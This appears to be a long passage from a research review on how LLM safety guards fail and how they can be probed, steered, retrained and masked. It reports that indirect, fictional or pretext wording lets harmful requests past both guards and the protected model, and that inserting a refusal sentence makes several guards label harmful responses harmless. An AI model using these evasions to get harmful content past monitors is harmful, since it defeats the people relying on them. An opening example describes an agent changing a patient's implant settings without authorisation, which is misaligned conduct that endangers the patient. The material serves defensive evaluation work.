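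Because each token's vector depends only on what came before it, TACIT can also score a trajectory while the agent is still working. In one example from Jiao and Anderson, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes the stimulation level, pulse duration and frequency without authorisation. TACIT's score stayed above the threshold and was 0.90 when the agent changed the settings, while the scores from Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 stayed below it throughout.

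But TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's opening request, before the agent had done anything. Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that a monitor with a fixed threshold would have intervened at that point, and that similar requests appear in trajectories where the agent goes on to refuse. The score may have reflected the risky subject more than the unauthorised act. Distinguishing the two would require labels for individual steps, but the six benchmarks label only whole trajectories.

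## Softened wording: a blind spot shared by the verdict and the internal states

On the tool-use pairs, a direction inside the guards separated trajectories that the verdict could not. Softened wording, however, lowers the internal reading along with the verdict. Karne measured both on harmful requests and recorded which requests the protected model answers. A guard's misses matter most on the answered requests, since a request that the protected model refuses does little damage even if the guard lets it through.

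### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared a version of each at three levels of explicitness. The original text was kept as the version for the level it matched, and a language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. An indirect version implies the aim, often through a hypothetical, a fictional frame or a pretext. A direct version states the aim plainly in neutral words. A blunt version states it outright and may add that the act is illegal or say whom it will hurt.

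Two language models, one of them the rewriter, checked that the versions asked for the same thing. Two people then checked 100 sets. They judged that 97 and 100 sets, respectively, kept the request the same, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83. They put all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

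The protected model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne drew eight replies to each version and counted the request as answered if a judge model found harmful help in at least one. By this rule, Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The difference does not seem to arise simply because the indirect requests were milder. For 297 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softer, two separate graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request.

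The three versions have the same intent in the sense that the same answer would satisfy all of them, but the evidence of that intent in the text can differ. Malice may be explicit in a blunt version and concealed by a pretext in an indirect one. The text is a guard's only input, so some drop in its score is reasonable, even if the resulting answer is just as dangerous.

Wording is also confounded with authorship. Only 14 of the original requests were indirect, so the rewriter, Claude, wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions, compared with 312 of the blunt ones. If Claude's style makes a guard less likely to flag a request, that would look like an effect of explicitness. Length is a less likely explanation, because every guard flags more at each step from indirect to direct to blunt, while the median length falls from 46 tokens to 20 and then rises to 32.

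### Recall on the requests that the protected model answers

An ordinary benchmark reports recall, the share of all harmful requests that a guard flags. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts and split recall by how Gemma responded to the request.

| Recall, % | Indirect, answered (340) | Indirect, refused (307) | Direct, answered (71) | Direct, refused (576) | Blunt, answered (12) | Blunt, refused (635) |
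|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 26 | 35 | 83 | 50 | 95 |
| Qwen3Guard | 26 | 55 | 69 | 91 | 75 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 47 | 63 | 73 | 89 | 75 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 55 | 63 | 39 | 78 | 42 | 77 |

Gemma refuses nearly all the blunt requests, and Llama Guard 3 flags 94% of them. Of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answers, Llama Guard 3 flags about 14. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the protected model. Qwen answered more requests than Gemma at every level, and Llama Guard 3 still flagged the indirect requests Qwen refused 3.4 times as often as the ones it answered. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged both groups at about the same rate.

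The comparison across levels is stronger because it uses the same 647 requests each time. Within a single level, the answered and refused requests are different, and Gemma may answer the milder ones. Karne checked this by harm category. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in all eight categories, by factors of 1.13 to 1.88, but requests in the same category can still differ in severity. Severity may also explain why gpt-oss-safeguard does worse on answered requests in direct wording than in indirect wording, since the 71 requests that Gemma answers even in direct wording are probably milder than most.

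The guards never see the protected model, so their misses can coincide with the prompts it answers only because of something in the text, and that something can be quite shallow. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. Even this classifier tended to give higher scores to the harmful prompts that a protected model refused than to those it answered, with a median AUROC of 0.62 over 15 protected models.

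On a separate set of reworded prompts, Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught refused harmful prompts 4.2 times as often as answered ones. This supports Karne's result, but they counted any reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unlisted words. Karne's judge assessed the content of each reply, and human annotators found that, if anything, it undercounted compliance.

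A laxer threshold helps some guards more than Karne's summary suggests. When WildGuard's threshold is set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, it misses 39 of the 344 requests that softer wording got past Gemma's refusals, down from 177. An operator might find that many false alarms intolerable, but the guard ranks most of these requests above most ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 3 still misses 272 at the same false-alarm rate. Its AUROC against ordinary prompts falls from 0.99 for blunt requests to 0.70 for indirect ones, so its problem is much more than a badly placed threshold.

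Running two guards together would help if they missed different requests. Karne combined WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, flagging a request if either one did and tightening both thresholds so that the pair flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The pair missed 203 of the 344, more than the 180 expected if their errors were independent and more than the 177 that WildGuard missed alone. Probes on Gemma's own hidden states (covered in a later section) showed the same weakness.

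### A harm readout that catches no more than the verdict

The guards' internal states may represent the harm in softened requests, with that information lost before the verdict. Karne tested this by adapting a method from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which located a harmfulness direction inside general-purpose models. For each guard, Karne computed a difference-of-means harm direction from activations in a band of middle layers at the last prompt token before the verdict, using a separate set of 128 harmful and 128 harmless reference prompts.

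A request's harm reading is its position along this direction, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary WildChat prompts, so a reading of +2 is two standard deviations above their average. The readout has its own threshold, set so that 1% of ordinary prompts exceed it, which makes the requests the readout catches comparable with those the verdict catches.

| | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
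| Average reading, indirect and answered | +0.80 | +2.22 |
| Average reading, indirect and refused | +2.01 | +2.94 |
| Average reading, blunt and refused | +3.81 | +4.40 |
| Readout threshold | +2.89 | +3.47 |
| Indirect and answered: caught by readout | 3% | 13% |
| Indirect and answered: caught by verdict | 4% | 26% |
| Indirect and refused: caught by readout | 23% | 40% |
| Indirect and refused: caught by verdict | 26% | 55% |

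The readout's catch rates are close to the verdict's in Llama Guard 3, but in Qwen3Guard the readout catches only half as many of the answered requests as the verdict does. An operator who replaced either model's verdict with this readout would not catch more of the requests that matter most.

The guard computes its verdict from its hidden states, so the hidden states as a whole contain at least as much information as the verdict. Qwen3Guard's figures therefore show that its verdict draws on something outside this one direction. In Llama Guard 3, the readout and the verdict have similar catch rates but may not catch the same requests. Three per cent of 340 is about ten requests and four per cent is about fourteen, and the two groups could in principle have no requests in common.

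The position of the reading may also make it resemble the verdict. Mishra and colleagues compared general-purpose models in pairs, using prompts that one model refused and the other answered. Each model's harm score tended to follow whether that model refused when read at the last token of the chat template, but hardly did at the last token of the user's instruction. This pattern appeared from about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. Karne's readings in Llama Guard 3 come from layers 14 to 21 of 32, at the end of the prompt, so they may already reflect the label the guard is about to produce. A reading at the end of the request would be a better test of whether the guard had detected the harm earlier.

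The choice of reference prompts also matters. Karne's harm direction comes from general harmful and harmless prompts and has to carry over to softened ones, whereas Jiao and Anderson's came from pairs edited in the same ways as the test pairs. Karne doesn't report fitting a probe inside the untouched guard to softened requests, both harmful and harmless, and testing it on other softened requests. Work on general-purpose models suggests that this might succeed. When Mishra and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 2,000 varied examples of each class, wrapping a harmful request in a persuasive argument no longer lowered its ranking. So the evidence counts against one harm direction, but another probe might still detect harm better from the same hidden states.

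### Steering Qwen3Guard towards blunt wording

The readings move with wording, but this doesn't show that the guard's verdict depends on wording inside the network. To test that, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the requests into two halves. For each request in one half, subtract the indirect version's activations from the blunt version's, at each of eight middle layers.
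2. Average these differences. The result at each layer is the explicitness direction.
3. Take the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma answers, and run them through the guard. At the same eight layers, add the direction to the activations at every token of the prompt.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and count how many verdicts cross the usual threshold.

At each layer, the change is

new *h* = old *h* + *α* · *s* · *e*

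where *e* is the explicitness direction with length 1, *s* is the average size of the shift from indirect to blunt, and *α* is the strength of the push. An *α* of 1 is what Karne calls one step.

For comparison, Karne repeated the procedure with three other directions of the same length. The first is the explicitness direction without the part that lies along the guard's harm direction. The second comes from 450 harmless WildChat prompts, which the rewriter had also put into three wordings, so it reflects no harmful content. The third is random. Without any push, the guard flags 26% of these requests. The table shows the share it flags at each push strength, with the change in the harm reading (in standard deviations) in brackets.

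| Direction added | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 0.2 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 42% (+0.6) | 57% (+1.2) | 91% (+2.4) | 100% (+3.3) |
| Explicitness, harm direction removed | 35% (+0.1) | 40% (+0.1) | 57% (+0.2) | 85% (−0.1) |
| Explicitness, from harmless text | 37% (+0.6) | 47% (+1.1) | 70% (+2.5) | 96% (+3.8) |
| Random | 27% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

Moving the activations half a step along the explicitness direction raises the flag rate from 26% to 91%, and a full step raises it to 100%. Random moves of the same size change almost nothing, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the effect. These results show that moving the activations along this direction can change the verdict, which a probe score can't show.

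The results also suggest that the harm readout is a poor measure of what the verdict depends on. With the harm direction removed, a full step makes the guard flag 85% of the requests but barely changes their harm reading. Half a step along the direction from harmless text raises the harm reading slightly more than half a step along the original direction, yet the flag rate is 21 percentage points lower. In both cases, an evaluator relying only on the harm reading would predict the verdicts badly.

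With the harm direction removed, a push of half a step raises the flag rate by 31 points instead of 65, which Karne describes as about half the effect surviving. But these figures don't divide the original effect into two parts, because Karne stretched the remaining direction back to full length. Suppose the shift from indirect to blunt wording is (3, 1) and the harm direction is (1, 0). Removing the harm direction leaves (0, 1), and stretching that to the original length gives about (0, 3.2), so the second number moves more than three times as far as in the original push. The result shows that something outside the harm direction can change the verdict, but it may exaggerate how much that part contributes when real wording changes.

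The name "step" is also a little misleading, because the residual stream carries each addition forward and the pushes at eight layers accumulate. Among the 344 requests, real blunt wording raises Qwen3Guard's harm reading by 2.1 standard deviations over the version that Gemma answers, and half a step raises it by 2.4. The smaller pushes are therefore more realistic, and at *α* = 0.2 the flag rate still more than doubles.

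Karne reports the push only on harmful requests. Testing it on harmless ones would help settle how to interpret these results. If the push makes the guard flag harmless requests just as readily, then the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. If it affects only harmful requests, the guard must combine bluntness with some trace of harmful content already in its activations, which would look more like the enforcement failure that Zhang and colleagues searched for in encoded requests. The opposite intervention, removing explicitness from blunt requests to see whether the guard stops flagging them, would test whether its normal verdicts depend on this direction.

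Karne rightly calls the result consistent with the shared blind spot, not proof of it. The result comes from one guard and one kind of intervention. Karne didn't try pushes at single layers or other ways of finding directions. Removing one harm direction also can't rule out information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

### Training on every wording under both labels

If the guard relies on wording as a shortcut, training data can be chosen to make that shortcut useless. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and held out 197 for testing, keeping all three versions of each request in the same set. Each training set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and after every run Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The figures below are percentages averaged over three runs.

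| Training data | Recall, indirect and answered | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall on 24 unseen test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55.3 |
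| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changed scores | 87.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52.4 |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminates the misses, but it replaces one shortcut with another, because the guard saw indirect wording only with the label "unsafe". It now flags 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings reduces this to 1.1%, while recall on the answered requests is still 88.9%, compared with 23.8% before training. The same rewriter softened both the harmful and the harmless prompts, so its style no longer reveals the label either.

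The remaining false positives are mainly on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain violent words. They aren't specific to training on the three wordings, since training on the original harmful requests alone produces a higher rate of false positives. The improvement comes from more than a greater readiness to flag. When the original guard's threshold is loosened to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it catches 62% of the answered requests and flags 8.0% of XSTest. The guard trained on both sides catches 81% and flags 5.8% of XSTest, even with its threshold tightened to flag only 0.5% of ordinary prompts.

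A more common remedy for false alarms reduced recall. Karne added 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that cautious models tend to refuse. These prompts often ask about sensitive subjects indirectly, as many attacks do. Adding them to the set of harmful requests in original wording cut recall on the answered requests to 3.5%, far below the untrained guard's. When they were added to the set with three wordings on both sides, that recall held at 91.4%, but recall on unseen requests framed as persuasion fell from 36.1% to 3.5%.

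The same recipe worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false alarms. Training on three wordings under both labels raised its recall on the answered requests from 4.8% to 90.5%, but the model then flagged 29.6% of XSTest. Adding the extra harmless requests and the penalty reduced this to 13.3%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on harmful requests paired with harmless twins, which keep the topic and the sensitive vocabulary and change only the intent. The source pool contains 155,769 such twins. This method complements Karne's, which varies the wording of a request and keeps its intent.

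Another approach needs no safety labels. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) generated paraphrases of responses and trained guards to give all the paraphrases of a response similar scores. This cut the average rate at which at least one paraphrase changed Llama Guard 3's label from 44.5% to 24.7%. But consistent labels can still be wrong. Training each guard towards the mean score made its labels more stable partly because the guards drifted towards calling everything safe. A target that leans towards the less safe scores in most cases gave better accuracy. On softened requests, a guard could similarly become consistent by failing to flag any version.

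### When the verdict improves more than the readout

Karne then took harm readings inside the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard. In the original guard, the average reading for indirect requests that Gemma answered was 0.72 standard deviations lower than for those it refused. After training on three wordings under both labels, the gap was 0.12. The readout put 95% of the answered requests above its threshold, and the verdict also flagged 95%. Training made the harm in softened requests readable along the harm direction, which suggests that the original guard's low readings came from what it had learned, not from a limit on what such a network can represent.

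Training on the original wordings alone instead widened the gap to 1.20, even though the share of answered requests flagged by the readout rose from 13% to 42%, and the share flagged by the verdict rose from 26% to 51%. The guard had become more sensitive to harm in general but no less dependent on how a request was phrased.

In the version with the penalty, mentioned earlier, the verdict flagged 95% of the answered requests, but the readout put only 69% above its threshold. At least 26 of every 100 answered requests were therefore flagged despite a harm reading that did not exceed the threshold. Anyone who took that reading for the guard's judgment would have concluded that the guard had failed to recognise harm in requests it was blocking.

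Karne suggests that the penalty held the harm direction in place, so more of the guard's improvement had to come from elsewhere. That fits the steering result, where the verdicts changed but the harm reading did not. However, the gap almost vanished in the single run with a weaker penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause. The 647 requests also include the 450 used in training.

The reverse can apparently happen too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned WildGuard on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. Its rate of refusing harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%, while the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in its last layer rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01 (the distance between the group means divided by the spread within the groups). They infer that training disrupted the step from hidden state to decision but left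 the internal distinction intact. Their evidence is thin, because they tested behaviour on only 20 prompts, where refusals fell from seven to one. They also counted refusals by keyword, which is an awkward measure for a guard that normally gives yes-or-no answers. The harmless prompts were simple factual questions, which are easy to separate from requests for weapons or malware. Repeating the test with WildGuard's own verdict score and closely matched prompts would show whether the guard had kept a distinction that its verdicts no longer reflected.

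## Refusal phrases: switching off parts of a guard to find what drives its verdict

Karne's steering experiment changed Qwen3Guard's verdicts by adding a direction to its activations. An evaluator can also remove parts of a guard and see which verdicts change. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Refusal Looks Safe* to study why some guards label a harmful response harmless when it also contains a sentence that sounds like a refusal.

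### How often the verdict changes

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families. They inserted three refusal sentences, one at a time, into each harmful response, and left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged. A guard failed on a response if it labelled the original harmful but at least one of the three edited versions harmless. As a control, they inserted three sentences that contained no refusal, such as an irrelevant fact. The table covers the 282 harmful responses in the WildGuardTest benchmark, with each sentence inserted at the start of the response.

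| Guard | Harmful responses caught before editing, % | Failures with refusal sentences, % | Failures with neutral sentences, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
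| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The failure rates are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard's 37.7% is therefore more than half of the responses it had caught. An attacker who could choose among the three sentences would cut its recall from 67% to 30%. The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. The first two words of one sentence changed 5% of WildGuard's verdicts, and the whole sentence changed 21%.

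For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusal sentences caused only about 2 percentage points more failures than neutral ones, or roughly six responses. Feng and colleagues say both guards use the shortcut, but this test is weak evidence for that. Llama Guard 3 8B did worse when the refusal sentence came at the end of a response. On a second benchmark, Aegis 2.0, it failed on 23.9% of harmful responses, though it had caught only 50.8% before the sentence was added. Feng and colleagues report results for neutral sentences only at the start of WildGuardTest responses, so any added sentence might have caused some of those failures.

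General-purpose models have the same weakness when they act as safety judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put an apologetic refusal in front of one of two identical answers and asked eleven models which answer was safer. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the plain copy by 49 points.

### The imbalance in the training data

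Feng and colleagues counted 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. In GuardReasoner's training data, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The imbalance arises because developers often build such datasets by taking harmless responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that comply. Labelling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be correct for 89% of the WildGuardMix responses.

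A pattern like this gives a guard the opportunity to learn a shortcut, but doesn't prove that the guard relies on it. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction for agent benchmarks, and requires testing with edits that preserve the safety-relevant content before concluding that a guard relies on the pattern. The inserted sentences meet that requirement, at least for WildGuard and GuardReasoner. It is less certain that the imbalance caused their reliance, because the nine guards also differ in base model, size and training method. In the three families tested at two sizes, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable.

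The two Nemotron guards, which barely distinguished refusal sentences from neutral ones, were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the danger or redirect the user instead of simply refusing. These examples teach a guard that a safe response need not be a refusal, but not that a response containing a refusal can be harmful, so they may not explain why these guards barely distinguished the two kinds of sentence. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same data, but add harmful responses containing refusal sentences, labelled harmful, to one copy's training set.

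Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, traced a similar bias on prompts to training data. They scored how strongly each word goes with a label:

score = p(word, label) × log [p(label | word) / p(label)]

A common word scores high if it appears much more often under one label than under the other. In WildGuard's data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt include the question mark, "What" and "How", because safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands. Tasawong and colleagues appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard's misses rose from about 5 to 20 and NemoGuard's from about 40 to 135, with the starting counts estimated from the recall they report. NemoGuard comes from the same project as Aegis 2.0, so making a guard resistant to refusal sentences in responses evidently doesn't make it resistant to keywords in prompts.

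They also tried to remove the bias by running WildGuard on each prompt with its words shuffled, then subtracting part of the resulting logits from the original ones. Reducing the effect of harmful-associated words at full strength raised average precision (the share of flags that are correct) from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. The same words contribute to wrong verdicts on some prompts and correct ones on others, so reducing their effect can also make some correct verdicts wrong.

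### One signal or two

A guard has legitimate reasons to recognise refusals, and five of the nine guards write a separate label for them. If the shortcut comes from the same components that produce this label, removing the shortcut would damage refusal recognition. Feng and colleagues compared the harm verdict with the refusal label on harmful responses that had a refusal sentence inserted. When the sentence changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label from "no" to "yes" in 62% of cases for WildGuard and 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

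The labels often change separately, but a single internal signal could produce that pattern. For example, a hypothetical guard measures harmful content as *h* and refusal wording as *r*. It labels a response as a refusal if *r* > 3 and as harmful if *h* > *r*.

| Response | *h* | *r* | Refusal? | Harm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal | 0 | 8 | Yes | Harmless |
| Harmful response A, refusal sentence added | 2 | 2.5 | No | Harmless |
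| Harmful response B, refusal sentence added | 5 | 4 | Yes | Harmful |

Without the added sentence, *r* is 0 for A and B, and the guard labels both correctly. Adding the sentence changes only the harm verdict on A and only the refusal label on B, although both changes come from *r*. A guard with two separate refusal signals could produce the same labels, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which design a guard has. Real networks can also behave alike but differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that all solved a task with 100% accuracy. The smallest group that carried the relevant information had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

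### Sparse component masking

To look inside the guards, Feng and colleagues adapted a method that Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SafeSeek* for chat models. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP neurons, which process the vector at one position. Masking multiplies the contribution of each head and each neuron by a gate:

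layer's addition = Σ (gate × head's contribution) + Σ (gate × neuron's contribution)

Each gate is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Training adjusts only the gates and leaves the guard's weights frozen. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so each gate is set by a continuous number, which training updates as if the switch were a smooth curve.

The gates divide the guard into a retained branch, which uses the components that are on, and a complementary branch, which uses only those that are off. Training minimises

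loss = 10 × *L*<sub>correct</sub> + *L*<sub>shortcut</sub> + 10 × *L*<sub>sparse</sub>

- *L*<sub>correct</sub> compares the retained branch's output with the original guard's output on 150 unedited responses, half of them refusals. It preserves ordinary verdicts and refusal labels.
- *L*<sub>shortcut</sub> compares the complementary branch's output with the original guard's mistaken output on harmful responses that begin with a refusal sentence (300 for most guards). It preserves the shortcut in the branch that Feng and colleagues will discard.
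- *L*<sub>sparse</sub> is the average share of heads and neurons in the complementary branch. It keeps most of the guard in use.

After training, they permanently zeroed the weights of the components that were off. These made up 0.7% of the components in Qwen3Guard 8B and 8.6% in WildGuard.

GuardReasoner needed different examples because it writes out its reasoning before the labels. Feng and colleagues paired two edited versions of the same response, one that fooled the guard and one that didn't. For the other guards, as the main text describes the loss, no term trains the retained branch to resist a refusal sentence, so any resistance is a by-product of what the complementary branch took away. But the mistaken outputs all call the response harmless. A complementary branch could match them by pushing every response towards "harmless", without any special connection to refusals. (The appendix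 suggests that the ordinary examples helped to train both branches, which would make so simple a solution less likely.)

### Fewer failures, more false alarms

Feng and colleagues first tested whether masking can suppress the shortcut without harming ordinary classification. Across the seven guards they masked, which did not include the two Nemotron guards, the average failure rate for sentences at the start of a response fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest. It also fell from 20.4% to 4.1% on Aegis 2.0 and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, although the masks were trained on no examples from either dataset. Failures from sentences at the end of WildGuardTest responses fell from 12.2% to 2.8%, even though the masks were trained only on sentences at the start. Feng and colleagues infer that the shortcut depends partly on the same components wherever the sentence appears.

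Average F1 on unedited WildGuardTest responses fell only from 75.3 to 75.0, so they conclude that masking broadly preserves ordinary performance. But the counts below, calculated from the F1 and recall they report for each guard, show a shift that F1 does not reflect.

| Guard | Failures, %, before → after | Harmful caught, of 282 | Harmless flagged, of 1,406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7 → 2.9 | 190 → 203 | 29 → 47 |
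| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 → 11.7 | 209 → 216 | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 → 8.5 | 213 → 220 | 42 → 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 → 0.4 | 181 → 218 | 79 → 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 → 0.4 | 176 → 218 | 37 → 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 → 0.4 | 216 → 207 | 68 → 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 → 0.0 | 229 → 232 | 69 → 72 |

Every masked guard flagged more harmless responses than before, and both sizes of Llama Guard 3 flagged more than twice as many. When a guard is more inclined to answer "harmful", any added sentence is less likely to change its verdict to harmless, so part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging.

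The results for neutral sentences support the same conclusion. Neutral sentences changed 4.3% of Llama Guard 3 8B's verdicts before masking, while refusal sentences changed only 0.4% after masking. If the mask had removed only a reaction to refusals, refusal sentences should still have changed about as many verdicts as neutral ones. After masking, the rates for refusal sentences on Llama Guard 3 1B and both sizes of Qwen3Guard were also well below those models' neutral rates, though the Qwen3Guard models gained few false alarms. Feng and colleagues don't report testing neutral sentences on the masked guards. They also don't report lowering an unmasked guard's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the masked guard and then repeating the test, which would show how much of the gain requires a mask.

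WildGuard is the best case for the method, because its failures fell by 35 points while it flagged only 18 more harmless responses. The result still depends on which components are masked. Masking only neurons cut WildGuard's failures to zero, but the guard then caught only 30% of harmful responses, so it had few correct verdicts to lose. Masking only heads left failures at 16.0%.

### Does refusal recognition survive?

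Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is partly separable from legitimate refusal recognition. Switching off the selected parts cut the share of harmful responses that an inserted sentence turned into apparent refusals from 25.3% to 7.7%. On unedited responses, the five guards with a refusal label still recognised 96.9% of refusals on average, down from 98.9%, and no guard's F1 for refusals changed by more than 2.1 points. WildGuard's recognition fell the most, with 6.9% of genuine refusals missed instead of 2.0%.

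An operator can suppress the shortcut and keep most of the guard's refusal recognition, which may be enough for practical purposes. The result is weaker as evidence about mechanism, because turning down a single shared signal could have the same effect. In the invented guard, halving *r* lowers the genuine refusal from 8 to 4, which still counts as a refusal. Response A drops to 1.25 and response B to 2, so the guard now labels both as harmful and as non-refusals. Masking has removed both errors and preserved refusal recognition, even though both depended on the same signal. Genuine refusals are easy cases because they score well above the threshold. Brief or hesitant refusals would be a harder test. So would checking the score behind the refusal label, which could fall a long way before the label changed. Stronger evidence would come from a second mask that damages refusal recognition and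 leaves the shortcut intact.

### Compared with probing, and with a random mask

Vocabulary, like length in encoded requests, is a superficial cue that probes could pick up on. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of linear safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after lexical cues were removed. Masking, like steering, tests what the verdict depends on.

But the mask was learned, and learning which components to switch off is itself a powerful way to fit data. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) used learned masks as probes to extract properties such as parts of speech from a pretrained model. The obvious control is to switch off the same number of heads and neurons in each layer at random, many times, to see whether removing that much of the guard reduces failures regardless of which components are removed. A closer control would switch off components whose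 removal affects ordinary verdicts about as much as the learned mask does. Feng and colleagues report neither control.

Even if zeroing the selected components has a larger effect than zeroing random ones, their role remains unclear. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions barely changed the preference, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons raised the preference by a roughly constant amount, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. In a guard, zeroing components that constantly favour "harmless"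 would act much like lowering the threshold for a "harmful" verdict. A useful variation on Feng and colleagues' experiment would avoid this by setting the components to their average value on ordinary responses.

A learned mask may also be one of several that work. In a second experiment, Yavuz patched groups of 12 neurons to change the answers to two-step questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group succeeded, two non-overlapping subsets of it could each change the model's preferred answer. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. Feng and colleagues trained with a single random seed. Repeating their search with other seeds and examples would show whether WildGuard's shortcut has a stable location or whether many different masks suppress it.

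## Turning a guard's hidden states into words and named features

Masking and steering show whether part of a guard affects its verdict, but the evaluator has to decide beforehand what to look for. A harm probe has the same limitation because it gives only a position on one scale. For the earlier request about how to kill a process in Linux, an evaluator might want to know what topic Llama Guard 3 recognised, whether it interpreted "kill" as ending a program, and whether it came close to choosing a hazard category such as violent crimes. Several methods are designed to get such answers from the hidden states, as words or as named features.

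### Reading a middle layer through the output vocabulary

The cheapest method is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the last step of the guard's computation and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

logits after layer ℓ = *U* · norm(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the guard's final rescaling, and *U* is the output matrix of stored token vectors. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary. As an invented example, the logits for the Linux request after layer 18 might be 9.1 for "terminal", 8.4 for "quit" and 3.0 for "murder", which would suggest the computing sense of "kill".

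The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent words along the same directions as the last layer, which is often untrue. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

logits after layer ℓ = *U* · norm(*A*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

The evaluator fits the matrix *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> and the vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub> so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

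Guard training probably makes both lenses less useful at the verdict position. Fine-tuning rewards only a high logit for the correct label there, so the late layers can push the vector towards "safe" or "unsafe" while the rest of it changes freely. After layer 31, the invented ranking might show "safe" with a score of 21, "unsafe" with 14, and "terminal" with 2, among thousands of unrelated words. The vector could still encode the topic along a different direction from the one the output matrix assigns to the word, and a trained probe might find it there.

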